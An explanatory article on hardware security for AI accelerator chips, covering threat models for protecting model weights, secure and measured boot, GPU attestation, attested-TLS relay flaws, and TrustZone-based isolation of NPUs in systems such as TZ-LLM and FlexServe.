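# Hardware security in AI accelerator chips: isolation, model encryption and resistance to physical attack

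## What is there to protect on an AI chip, and from whom?

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, built to run neural networks fast. Accelerators include the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and the neural processing units (NPUs) that sit beside an ordinary processor in phones, cameras and microcontrollers. They mainly multiply incoming data by the model's weights, a very large set of stored numbers fixed during training. Running a trained model on a new input is called inference. Hardware security for accelerators means the chip features that stop unauthorised people from reading or changing the weights and the data being processed.

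The weights can be worth a great deal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of the model's layers, but RAND judged this harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

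### The path of one inference

When a chatbot runs on a rented GPU server, its model begins as a file in storage, which the operator usually encrypts. The user's browser encrypts each question before sending it over the internet. Engineers call the stored file "data at rest" and the question on its way to the server "data in transit". *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, adds "data in use", meaning data that a processor is working on. Most of the security problems on an accelerator arise while data is in use.

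When the service starts, the host (the server's main processor with its operating system) decrypts the weights into its own memory. It then sends them over PCIe, the standard link between a server and its add-in cards, into the accelerator's memory. On data-centre GPUs, that memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the GPU's processor. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that the weights stay there unchanged for as long as the service runs, that the compute units read them on every pass through the model, and that a single deployment may answer millions of requests.

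The user's prompt follows the same path. The host decrypts it and sends it over PCIe to the GPU, which builds a key-value cache from it to store intermediate results for the conversation so far. The GPU returns the answer token by token to host memory, where the host encrypts it before sending it to the user. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that in an ordinary deployment all of this material is plaintext, readable without a key, both in host memory and on the links between the chips. Even if those were encrypted, the compute units would still need plaintext to calculate on. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by allowing calculation on encrypted data, but the Confidential Computing Consortium rates its speed as low.

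Sources disagree about whether data in GPU memory is encrypted when the GPU's own protections are on, but the view that it is not is better supported. Jain and colleagues write that current NVIDIA hardware controls who may read that memory but leaves the contents as plaintext, because encrypting every access would slow the GPU too much. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also treats accelerator memory as a place where data is unencrypted during computation. Asad and Grunseid write that data and weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured performance and took the security guarantee as given.

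On a microcontroller with a small NPU, the path is much shorter. The weights sit in flash memory, often on the same chip, and the NPU reads them from there or from on-chip working memory. The input may come from a microphone or camera soldered to the same board. An attacker has fewer wires to tap but can buy the device, which contains the whole path.

### What needs protecting

A model's owner wants to keep its weights secret, and users may want to keep their prompts and answers secret, including from the model's owner. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private inference, aims to keep the weights from the user and the prompt from the service provider. The weights need almost no extra protection in that design, because the model runs on the provider's server and the user sees only the output. They need more when the provider rents the server from another company or ships the model inside a product.

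Even if the weights are encrypted, a user can send many carefully chosen prompts and reconstruct or imitate the model from the answers. *SpliTEE* leaves this kind of theft out of scope. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect, partly because they can be used this way.

Integrity is separate from secrecy. Someone who can alter a model's weights can make it give wrong answers, perhaps only on inputs they choose, without reading the weights. Altering the firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the chip, is worse because a malicious version could switch off the other protections or copy the weights out.

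The chip's device identity keys also need protection. The manufacturer places these keys in the chip, which uses them to sign attestations, or reports of what the chip is and what it runs. A model's owner may release the decryption key for the weights only to a machine with a valid report. Anyone who extracts an identity key may be able to make a fake machine pass for a genuine one and so obtain the decryption key from the owner.

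A defence has to protect data at every stage from prompt to output. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for encrypting prompts before they enter the system, protecting weights in accelerator memory, isolating the computation from the host, and keeping outputs encrypted until they reach the recipient.

### Encryption, integrity checks, freshness and the TEE

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It hides the content but not the timing or amount of traffic, and it does not by itself stop anyone from overwriting the scrambled data.

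An integrity check detects overwriting. The chip computes a short tag from the data and a secret key, stores the tag with the data, and computes it again when it reads the data back. If the tags differ, someone has changed the data. AES-GCM, the cipher that Asad and Grunseid found in use on the PCIe link of a protected GPU, produces both the encrypted data and the tag.

A valid tag proves that the chip wrote this data at some point, but not that the data is the latest version. An attacker who records a block of memory with its tag, waits for the chip to update it and then puts the old pair back will pass the check. Freshness is the guarantee against such replay, and it requires the chip to keep track of versions in a form the attacker cannot roll back. This takes space and time, so freshness is the guarantee most likely to be missing. Asad and Grunseid count replay among the kinds of tampering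 that the server's hardware detects, but the Confidential Computing Consortium calls integrity, rollback and replay a grey area that some vendors cover and others do not, so a buyer has to check each product.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment in which outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Keeping the code secret is optional. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the usual cycle. The processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload, computes on the decrypted data inside the enclave, and encrypts the result before writing it back to memory.

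The enclave shrinks the trusted computing base, the set of components in which a single bug can undo the protection. That set no longer includes the host's boot firmware, operating system or hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines). ANSSI warns that in practice cloud providers often put some of their own software back inside the protected part.

None of these protections keeps a service running. The Confidential Computing Consortium places attacks on availability outside the threat model of current hardware TEEs. This exclusion seems unavoidable, because whoever runs the host can always shut it down. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists availability among its goals, but it covers whole facilities, including their guards, networks and staff.

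### Two settings, four attackers

Most of the chips in this field work in one of two settings. In one, the device is in a customer's hands. MITRE (2026), in a draft threat model for confidential computing, notes that attackers of embedded devices often have physical access. The attacker may be the customer, who can work on the device with lab tools for as long as needed and buy more units to replace any that are destroyed. If every unit carries the same model, extracting it from one unit exposes it for all of them, even if each unit encrypts it under a different key. The user's own data is at risk mainly from malware or thieves.

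In the other setting, the model runs on a rented server. The model's owner controls the software but, as Jain and colleagues put it, gives up physical control of the hardware, and other customers may share the same machines and network. Guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the server but don't protect it from the company that employs the guards. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that confidential virtual machines (virtual machines that run inside a TEE) do not promise protection against physical attack, so customers rely on a trustworthy provider, yet attestation gives no information about who operates the machine. A genuine chip can send an equally valid report from a guarded data center or from someone's garage.

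Four attackers cover most of what can go wrong in these settings, and the letters below keep the same meaning throughout.

- Attacker A runs software on the same machine without controlling it: another customer's virtual machine, or a malicious app on a phone. Operating systems have long defended against this attacker. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, describe the historical Linux threat model as attackers among ordinary programs, plus a limited set of outsiders who reach the system through networks or ports. A stranger's GPU on the same interconnect, one of the positions that Jain and colleagues study, fits best here too.
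- Attacker B is the operator with full control of the host, or an intruder who has gained the same control. B can read and write ordinary host memory and change a workload before it starts, all without touching the machine.
- Attacker C has brief physical access and cheap tools. The tools really are cheap: RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device.
- Attacker D has a laboratory, can open the chip's package and probe the circuits inside, and has weeks to do it.

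ANSSI uses a similar list. Its "tenant" corresponds to A and its "malicious admin" to B. Its "physical attacker" covers both C and D, a range that seems wide enough to be worth splitting. ANSSI also lists the manufacturer and its supply chain, who might hold copies of the keys inside the chips. A to D exclude them because no feature on a chip offers much defence against the people who made it.

The line between C and D matters because it is close to the one the Confidential Computing Consortium drew in 2022 between attacks in and out of scope. The Consortium included basic physical attacks, such as monitoring a bus or plugging a hostile device into a port, and excluded long, invasive ones that use electron microscopes. Chip makers put fewer attacks in scope. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small board placed between a memory module and its slot. The attack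 takes three minutes, according to an account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). It also requires a compromised operating-system kernel, so it combines the powers of B and C. Intel (2025) replied that such attacks remain out of scope. Schneier objected that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access.

Schneier's objection is strongest for rented servers, where B and C can be the same company, because an operator that controls the host can also send a technician to the rack. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It tells customers worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use their own physically protected hardware. It still recommends the technology as an additional layer of defence, which seems right, because many real intruders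 attack only through software.

### RAND's five security levels

Attackers A to D differ in their position, whereas the best-known scale for the security of model weights ranks attackers by their resources. RAND built the scale in 2024 from interviews with some thirty experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. Each security level (SL) should stop an attacker of matching "operational capacity" (OC). The follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions unchanged.

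| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources | Some hardware-related measures new at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Devices with a root of trust; best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Central key management; encryption in transit; guarded data centres |
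| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Dedicated devices for weights; security-minded hardware sourcing |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Advanced side-channel defences; formal verification of key hardware |

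The two scales do not line up row by row. Attacker A might be an amateur with a borrowed exploit or an intelligence service that prefers to work remotely. Attacker C's tools can fit an OC1 or OC2 budget, but the attacker still has to reach the machine, which is easy for a device on a shop shelf and hard in a guarded data centre. Attacker D probably starts around OC3. RAND's list also includes bribery, extortion and armed break-in, so a perfect chip would not by itself bring a company to any level.

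RAND's scale suits small devices poorly. RAND had in mind frontier models, whose weights fill terabytes, and counted on that size to make copying easier to notice or prevent. The weights in a microcontroller are so small that limiting the output rate would hardly delay a thief.

In 2024 the experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, though RAND said it was not yet ready for production and that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". The experts disagreed sharply about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

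Two developments in 2026 changed how the scale is used more than they changed its thresholds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original levels "weight security levels" and added a parallel set for algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. Protections on the accelerator matter mainly for the weight levels. Thiergart and colleagues drafted requirements for the top level, SL5, for an industry task force that wants it to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Under these requirements, accelerators would have to protect a model even when the host is compromised, the links are tapped and the hardware is under physical attack, which combines B, C and D. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

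Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI systems available by April 2026 had made offensive hacking skills much more accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. An amateur with $1,000 can therefore attempt more than the 2024 table indicates. This strengthens attackers A and B most directly because they work entirely in software, while C and D still have to get hold of the machine.

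## How does a chip prove which firmware it is running?

Because a chip's other protections depend on its firmware, chip makers protect the firmware first. Secure boot keeps the chip from running firmware that its maker did not sign. Measured boot records which firmware the chip ran, and attestation sends a signed copy of that record to a remote customer.

### Secure boot

Secure boot starts from a small program in read-only memory (ROM) and a set of one-time fuses, neither of which software can rewrite. The fuses are tiny links that the maker can burn once and nobody can restore. In the factory, the maker burns a hash of its public signing key into them. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes. It takes up less fuse space than the full key, and one hash can cover several keys, so the maker can change keys later.

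The boot then runs in this order:

1. At power-on, the processor starts with the ROM program. No other code runs before it.
2. The ROM program loads the first piece of firmware, along with a public key and a signature. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses, so an attacker's own key fails here.
3. It uses the key to check the signature on the firmware. If anyone has altered the firmware since the maker signed it, the check fails and the boot stops.
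4. It compares the firmware's version number with a counter in the fuses and rejects anything older.
5. It hands control to the firmware, which checks the next piece in the same way, and so on until the whole chip is running.

An old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so without the counter an attacker could install it and exploit the hole. With each important security fix, the maker burns another fuse, which permanently blocks all earlier versions, even if the new one turns out to be faulty.

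Nobody can patch a bug in the ROM program after the chip leaves the factory. Disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment can make a processor skip a check. Anyone who steals the maker's private signing key can sign malicious firmware that passes every check.

### Measured boot

A remote customer can't see whether secure boot worked or which of many signed releases the chip loaded. Measured boot addresses this by making the chip's keys depend on its firmware. The specification of Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, describes this method in detail. A root of trust is the small fixed part of a chip, including its secret key, on which all other checks depend. CHIPS Alliance (2024), an open-hardware consortium, first released the specification in March 2024 and revised it in July 2025.

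The derivation uses HMAC, a standard function that mixes a secret with other data in such a way that nobody can work back from the result to the secret. Slightly simplified, it has two steps:

- seed 1 = HMAC(device secret, hash of the first firmware and the security state)
- seed 2 = HMAC(seed 1, hash of the main firmware)

The chip turns each seed into a pair of signing keys. These keys depend on the chip's "security state", which includes whether someone has unlocked its debugging features, so a chip in debug mode gets different keys even if its firmware is genuine.

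In a toy version with small numbers, mixing means multiplying two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101. The device secret is 37, the first firmware hashes to 58 and the main firmware to 45. Seed 1 is then 25 (37 × 58 = 2,146, which leaves 25), and seed 2 is 14. If an attacker changes the first firmware so that its hash becomes 12, seed 1 becomes 40 and seed 2 becomes 83, although the main firmware is the same. The attacker's chip cannot sign with the key that belongs to 14. Real chips use HMAC because anyone could reverse the multiplication to recover 37.

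Each stage passes on only the seed the next stage needs. An intruder who breaks into the main firmware finds seed 2 but not seed 1, so they cannot work out the key that a different main firmware would have had. Each stage also issues a certificate for the next stage's public key that includes the hash of the next stage's firmware, so an outsider can see which firmware the key belongs to.

### Attestation on an NVIDIA H100

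To begin attestation, the verifier (the program that checks the chip on the customer's behalf) sends the chip a fresh random number as a challenge. The chip returns this number and its measurements under one signature. An attacker can't reuse a report recorded while the firmware was still clean, because it would contain the wrong number.

NVIDIA has published little about how its H100 data-centre GPU proves which firmware it is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) reconstructs much of the process by tracing NVIDIA's driver and comparing the results with the company's patents. Several small security processors inside the GPU start one after another, and some servers add an external root-of-trust chip in front of them. The driver delivers part of the firmware through ordinary, unprotected memory. This is safe as long as the GPU copies the firmware before checking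 NVIDIA's signature on its own copy, which is the order the paper describes. The GPU then combines a secret from its fuses with measurements of the firmware to derive its attestation key, much as in the toy example.

A verifier can trust a signature from that key only if it knows that the key belongs to a real H100. To confirm this, it needs a chain of five certificates, each containing the public key used to check the signature on the next.

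| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own stored copy | NVIDIA's starting point, which signs itself |
| Model | NVIDIA's driver | An intermediate authority (the "model" is the chip's, not an AI model) |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's driver | The authority that signs individual GPUs' identities |
| Device identity | The GPU | This particular GPU, through a key burned in at manufacture |
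| Attestation | The GPU | The key that signs the report |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a false root and a false certificate chain to match. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. However, a thief who has extracted a GPU's key can sign forged reports until NVIDIA learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

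The verifier then checks the report itself, which has 64 measurement records. Each holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block identifies the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. The verifier uses these version numbers to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA, checks the files' signatures through a second certificate chain, and compares the measurements with the allowed values. If any measurement does not match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to "ready" and start work.

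The 64 records cover only the GPU settings that NVIDIA chose as most important for security, because hashing every register and all of the memory would be impractical. A match is therefore evidence only about those settings.

The verifier often runs inside the confidential virtual machine that uses the GPU. A remote customer must also check that virtual machine, because a tampered one could report success whatever the GPU returned. Intel now offers a service that attests the virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure (Intel, 2026).

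### Caliptra and the chips that carry it

Microsoft says it founded Caliptra in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. Chip designers build Caliptra into their own processors, and anyone can inspect its circuit design and firmware. According to the specification, it occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre, and its start-up time, including the certificates, is under 200 milliseconds.

Building the root of trust into the main chip makes it more secure against physical attack, because wires inside the chip are much harder to reach. If the root of trust is a separate chip, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can get around it by placing an interposer, a small board that alters the traffic, on the wires that connect it to the main chip.

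With Caliptra, both the chip's vendor and the hardware's owner, such as a cloud company, sign the firmware. If the chip's fuses contain a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra will start only firmware that has both signatures, so the vendor can't push an update that the owner has not approved. Each certificate also has two signatures, one conventional and one designed to withstand quantum computers. The hardware engine for the quantum-resistant signatures is more than four times the size of Caliptra's processor core, according to figures that Microsoft (2025) presented at the Hot Chips conference.

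The Caliptra specification excludes attackers who open the chip's package, so most of what attacker D can do is out of scope. It covers fault injection and power analysis only as a "strong recommendation" and leaves the physical countermeasures to each chip maker. Two chips with the same Caliptra block could therefore differ a lot in how well they withstand attacker C.

No maker seems to have publicly confirmed that a particular data-centre AI accelerator contains Caliptra, although some that do may well be in use. CHIPS Alliance lists commitments from Google and Microsoft for their own cloud chips and from AMD for server products, but does not name an accelerator. Microsoft reported "broad adoption" in October 2025, but the market analysts at ABI Research found that vendors had not yet announced any product lines with Caliptra and expected the pace to pick up in 2026. When AMD (2026) launched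 its MI400 series of data-centre GPUs, it listed secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but did not mention Caliptra. Axiado does name one of its own chips, but it is an "AI-enabled" chip for managing and securing servers, not a data-centre AI accelerator.

Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that Chromebooks now on sale contain OpenTitan, another open root of trust. lowRISC, one of the project's partners, says that Google expected to start using it in data centres later in 2026 and that Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's parts.

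### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation shows which firmware a chip is running, but not whether that firmware is secure. Genuine firmware with a security hole passes attestation as long as the maker's reference values allow that version. The chip also takes most of its measurements when it loads the firmware, so an attacker who exploits a hole afterward can still use the clean version's attestation key. Gu and colleagues found unencrypted control data in the traffic between processor and GPU on H100s running NVIDIA's own firmware. Attestation would not have revealed this, because the GPUs were working as NVIDIA had designed them.

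The customer also has to trust the manufacturer. For the H100, NVIDIA burns the identity keys into the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. If NVIDIA were dishonest or a government compelled it, the company could sign malicious firmware and publish matching reference values, and every check would pass. An open design such as Caliptra helps outsiders find mistakes and back doors in the design, but it can't prove that a finished chip matches it.

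The factory is another weak point. CHIPS Alliance warns chip makers to consider whether the equipment that writes device secrets could leak them or put the same secret into several chips. To reduce this risk, the new owner can burn extra random bits into a Caliptra chip on delivery. The chip then derives a new identity that a thief cannot reproduce from the factory secret alone. This works only if the owner's first registration of the chip is secure, because the thief could still impersonate the chip at that point.

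A report also does not show where the machine is or who runs it, as Rezabek and colleagues pointed out. In 2026 researchers showed how an attacker on the network could exploit this gap.

### Connections that reach the wrong machine

Before sending a prompt or a decryption key, the customer's software must verify that its encrypted connection ends in the machine that produced the attestation report. TLS, the protocol that secures web browsing, encrypts the connection. Engineers call its combination with attestation "attested TLS". In ordinary TLS, the server proves its identity with a certificate in its own name during the handshake, the opening exchange in which both sides agree on keys.

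*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two forms of attested TLS, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, that send the attestation report in place of this certificate. The report shows that the client has reached a genuine TEE with the right software, but not whose TEE it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any machine in the world that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who has broken into one such machine, perhaps with physical tools in a garage, can use it against every customer of the service.

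A second attack, relaying, works even when the client checks the server's identity. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) studied designs that send the report during the handshake. Designers fill a small free field in the report with data meant to tie it to the current connection. The paper used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of filling this field, and none prevented relaying. Four used a single value: the client's random number from TLS, a separate random number for attestation, a value derived from the client's opening message, or the server's public key. The other three combined these values.

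The attack is simplest when the field holds only the client's random number. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine machine, gets a valid report and passes it to the client. The client accepts the report and sends its secrets to the attacker.

If the field includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, so "none of the seven" somewhat overstates the risk. Private keys can still leak through a software bug or a poor source of random numbers. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) adds that a valid report confirms which key is in the field, but not how the server generated it or whether anyone else has a copy.

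The difficulty arises because the report is sent before the two sides have derived the key that will encrypt the customer's data, so nothing in the report can depend on that key.

The affected products included Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and an AI service from Meta. Sardar notes in a talk abstract that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the attack. The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. By September 2026, a working group of the Confidential Computing Consortium had archived its vulnerable code and one affected draft standard had been withdrawn by its authors, but Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable. They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because the known hardware attacks have lower scores. That comparison is unreliable because TEE.fail,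 for instance, has no score.

Diversion and relaying need different remedies. Against diversion, the client has to check who runs the server as well as what the server runs. *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), asks for attestation to complement the usual identity check and for the report to be linked to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a proof of which organisation the machine belongs to, on the grounds that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. This proof would rule out a machine in a garage, but it would not help a customer who distrusts the named organisation, which on a rented server may be both attacker B and attacker C.

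Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the handshake as a defence against relaying. As Sardar (2026) describes it, the client and server first complete an ordinary TLS handshake. The client then sends a request over that connection, and the server answers with a signed message that contains the report. The client can repeat the request during a long session, which a check at the start does not allow. Sardar's group was still analysing its own version of this design in 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, a related system that ties attestation to the current connection without changes to applications, TLS libraries or certificates.

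Relaying is also a problem inside large AI systems. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks contain dozens of GPUs, processors and switches, and a customer needs proof that all the reports come from parts of the same rack. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA said that one of the challenges it had met was tying these parts together so that nobody can relay a report or substitute a component.

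## How are secure and non-secure work kept apart on a small AI chip?

Secure boot and attestation cover the firmware that a chip starts with. A phone or a smart camera then runs a lot of other software beside that firmware, and some of it may be hostile. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones and many microcontrollers, offers a technology called TrustZone for keeping the two apart. TrustZone divides one chip into a secure domain, for keys and a few small trusted programs, and a non-secure domain, for the ordinary operating system and its apps. (Arm calls them "worlds".)

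The operating system belongs on the untrusted side because it is too large to be free of bugs. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of about 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities for Linux, on which Android runs. TrustZone must therefore protect secure work from a malicious app (attacker A) even after the app has exploited one of these bugs and gained attacker B's control of the operating system.

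### Marks on the bus

When a processor reads or writes memory, it sends a transaction over the bus, the shared wiring that connects the parts of the chip. With TrustZone, each transaction carries an address and a mark, either secure or non-secure. The hardware sets the mark, so non-secure software can't forge it. Filters in front of memory and devices check the mark and block transactions that their settings don't allow.

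On a phone, one filter can set aside up to eight regions of memory as secure, each a single unbroken stretch (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *TZ-LLM*). Another filter blocks non-secure access to the control registers of secure devices. A program can cross between the secure and non-secure domains only through a small monitor, the most privileged software on the processor.

Microcontrollers don't use the monitor. Each address is either secure or non-secure, and the processor is in the secure state when it runs code from a secure address. Non-secure code can enter secure code only at marked entry points.

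### Why an NPU is harder to confine

An NPU reads and writes memory without the processor's help, which engineers call direct memory access (DMA). Software gives it the address of a list of commands, and the NPU fetches the weights and the input and writes back the results. Its memory transactions therefore need their own marking as secure or non-secure.

The NPU's transactions must be marked secure or non-secure to match the software controlling it at the time. If they are marked secure but non-secure software can give the NPU commands, an attacker can use it to copy secrets out of secure memory. If they are marked non-secure, the weights have to sit in memory that non-secure software can also read.

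The NPU's driver, the software that operates it, is also large. Wang and colleagues estimate that the Linux driver for one NPU from the Chinese chip company Rockchip, together with the parts of Linux it needs, has over 60,000 lines of code. The secure operating system in their prototype has 17,000, so moving the driver into the secure domain would more than quadruple the amount of code in which one bug could expose everything.

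### A worked example: the STM32N6

The STM32N6 is a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics (ST) with an Arm processor, 4.2 MB of working memory and an NPU that ST says performs 600 billion operations a second. Its public manual describes how the marks and filters work for an NPU. Besides the secure mark, each transaction carries a privilege mark, which separates the operating system from ordinary programs, and a compartment number from 0 to 7.

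Secure software decides whether non-secure software may start the NPU by configuring a filter on the NPU's control registers. If the filter lets non-secure commands through, the chip forces all of the NPU's own transactions to be non-secure, whatever its other settings. The manual's chapter *Resource isolation framework security controller (RIFSC)* calls this rule "secure guard". The hardware therefore blocks the copying trick even if a programmer has mistakenly marked the NPU as secure.

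Three filters divide up the 2 MB of memory set aside for the neural processing unit (NPU), in blocks of 4 KB, according to STMicroelectronics' *Resource Isolation Framework (RIF) overview for STM32N6*. Two cover the NPU's own routes to that memory and one covers the processor's. The programmer has to enter the same division into all three, because a mismatch could leave one route open. Blocked reads return zero, and blocked writes have no effect. After a reset, any software can command the NPU, but the filters let through only secure, privileged transactions from the processor's compartment, so the NPU can't access the memory behind them until secure software changes the settings.

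**How its state is cleared.** ST expects that several companies may want to keep private models on the same chip. The chapter *System security* gives each of these "tenants" its own compartment number. To hand the NPU from one tenant to the next, the secure operating system has to:

1. close the NPU's control registers to the old tenant's program;
2. replace the encryption keys in the NPU;
3. clear the NPU's registers and internal memory;
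4. give the NPU the new tenant's compartment number, which the memory filters check;
5. open the control registers to the new tenant's program, and only while that program is running.

Any software that can reach the control registers can also reach all the data the NPU can. The NPU's cache, which holds copies of recently used data, does not need to be emptied at each handover. The chip treats the compartment number and the secure mark as part of each entry's address, so a new tenant's requests never match an old tenant's entries. The privilege mark is not part of the address, so software has to empty the cache before lowering the NPU's privilege.

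Nearly all of this isolation depends on the secure operating system performing every step correctly, and the tenants must trust it to do so. They also need the debug port to be locked, because an attached debugger passes every compartment check by default.

Arm's own small NPU, the Ethos-U55, relies less on software. According to its manual (Arm, 2021), software can change the NPU's security level only during a reset, and every reset clears all of the NPU's registers and memories, so a switch between domains always clears them. The processor also can't reset the NPU to a higher security level than the processor's own. The rest of the chip still has to filter the NPU's transactions and protect the stored model from tampering, and device makers have to turn the protection on. The sample setup in Nordic Semiconductor's *Corstone SSE-300 with Ethos-U55/U65 Example Subsystem for Arm Ecosystem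 FVP* makes the NPU non-secure and unprivileged. A product that kept this setting would have its weights in memory that non-secure software can read.

### Taking turns: TZ-LLM

A camera that runs a single model can keep its NPU in the secure domain permanently. On a phone, this would prevent photo editing, text recognition and other ordinary apps from using the NPU, so phone makers normally leave it in the non-secure domain. A language model in the secure domain then has to run on the processor alone. In a test by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, took 164 seconds just to read a 512-token prompt under these conditions.

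Secure and non-secure work can share an NPU if each domain has a full driver and the NPU is switched between them. This adds a lot of code, and each switch took 32 milliseconds on the Rockchip NPU, mostly because the driver had to set up the device again.

TZ-LLM splits the driver for the neural processing unit (NPU) in two. The ordinary driver stays in the non-secure domain and continues to manage power and the job queue. A secure driver of about 1,000 lines only starts secure jobs and handles their completion. Each secure job appears in the ordinary queue as an empty placeholder. When its turn comes, the ordinary driver hands over the NPU, and the secure driver checks a sequence number so that the untrusted side can't repeat or reorder jobs. The secure driver then blocks new non-secure commands and waits for any running non-secure job to finish before it opens secure memory to the NPU,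 because a job that was still running could read the model's weights.

Memory is the other bottleneck. The weights of Llama-3-8B take up about 8 GB, and TrustZone's filter requires them to be in one contiguous block. Reserving that much permanently would leave a phone too little memory for other apps, while clearing it on demand means moving those apps' data. With decryption, loading and other preparation included, a cold start added 11.6 seconds. Because a model uses its layers in a fixed order, TZ-LLM can allocate memory for later layers, load them and decrypt them while the NPU works on earlier ones.

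On a small board with a Rockchip processor, TZ-LLM cut the time to the first token by 76 to 91 percent compared with a secure version without the NPU or the overlapping. Compared with an unprotected version that used the same overlapping, it took on average 5 to 28 percent longer to produce the first token, depending on the model and the task, and was 1 to 5 percent slower at generating the rest of the answer.

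### FlexServe

TZ-LLM does other work while it waits for a contiguous block of memory. FlexServe removes the wait by letting the ordinary operating system manage memory that the operating system can't read.

FlexServe isolates the model's memory with a processor feature intended for virtual machines. Beneath the operating system's own address tables, the processor has a second set that controls which physical memory the operating system can access. In FlexServe, a monitor of about 4,500 lines of code manages this second set. When the model needs memory, the operating system picks free pages (small blocks) from anywhere, and the monitor blocks the operating system and other devices from accessing them. On a board with 8 GB already in use, obtaining 8 GB took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44.

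When apps run short of memory, the operating system requests pages back and the secure program selects which to release. It releases weights first, because it can wipe them and reload them later. It has to encrypt and save the key-value cache before releasing the pages that hold it.

FlexServe uses one NPU driver for both secure and non-secure jobs. For a secure job, the monitor moves the driver's code and data into a sandbox that the operating system can't reach and restricts the NPU to protected pages, so the NPU can't copy weights into ordinary memory. The switch takes 0.21 milliseconds. The driver enters the sandbox with whatever state the operating system left in it. Wu and colleagues argue that this is harmless because starting an NPU job does not depend on earlier state. Someone would have to check that again for every new driver.

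Wu and colleagues tested FlexServe on a NanoPC-T6, a development board with eight processor cores, 16 GB of memory and an NPU rated at 6 trillion operations a second. The models had 1.7 to 8 billion 8-bit weights. The researchers compared FlexServe with three systems they built: an unprotected one, a simple TrustZone version that runs on the processor alone, and an optimised TrustZone version that uses the NPU and overlapping but still needs contiguous memory. They report that FlexServe produced the first token 10.05 times as fast as the simple version and 2.44 times as fast as the optimised one on average, though results varied considerably between tests.

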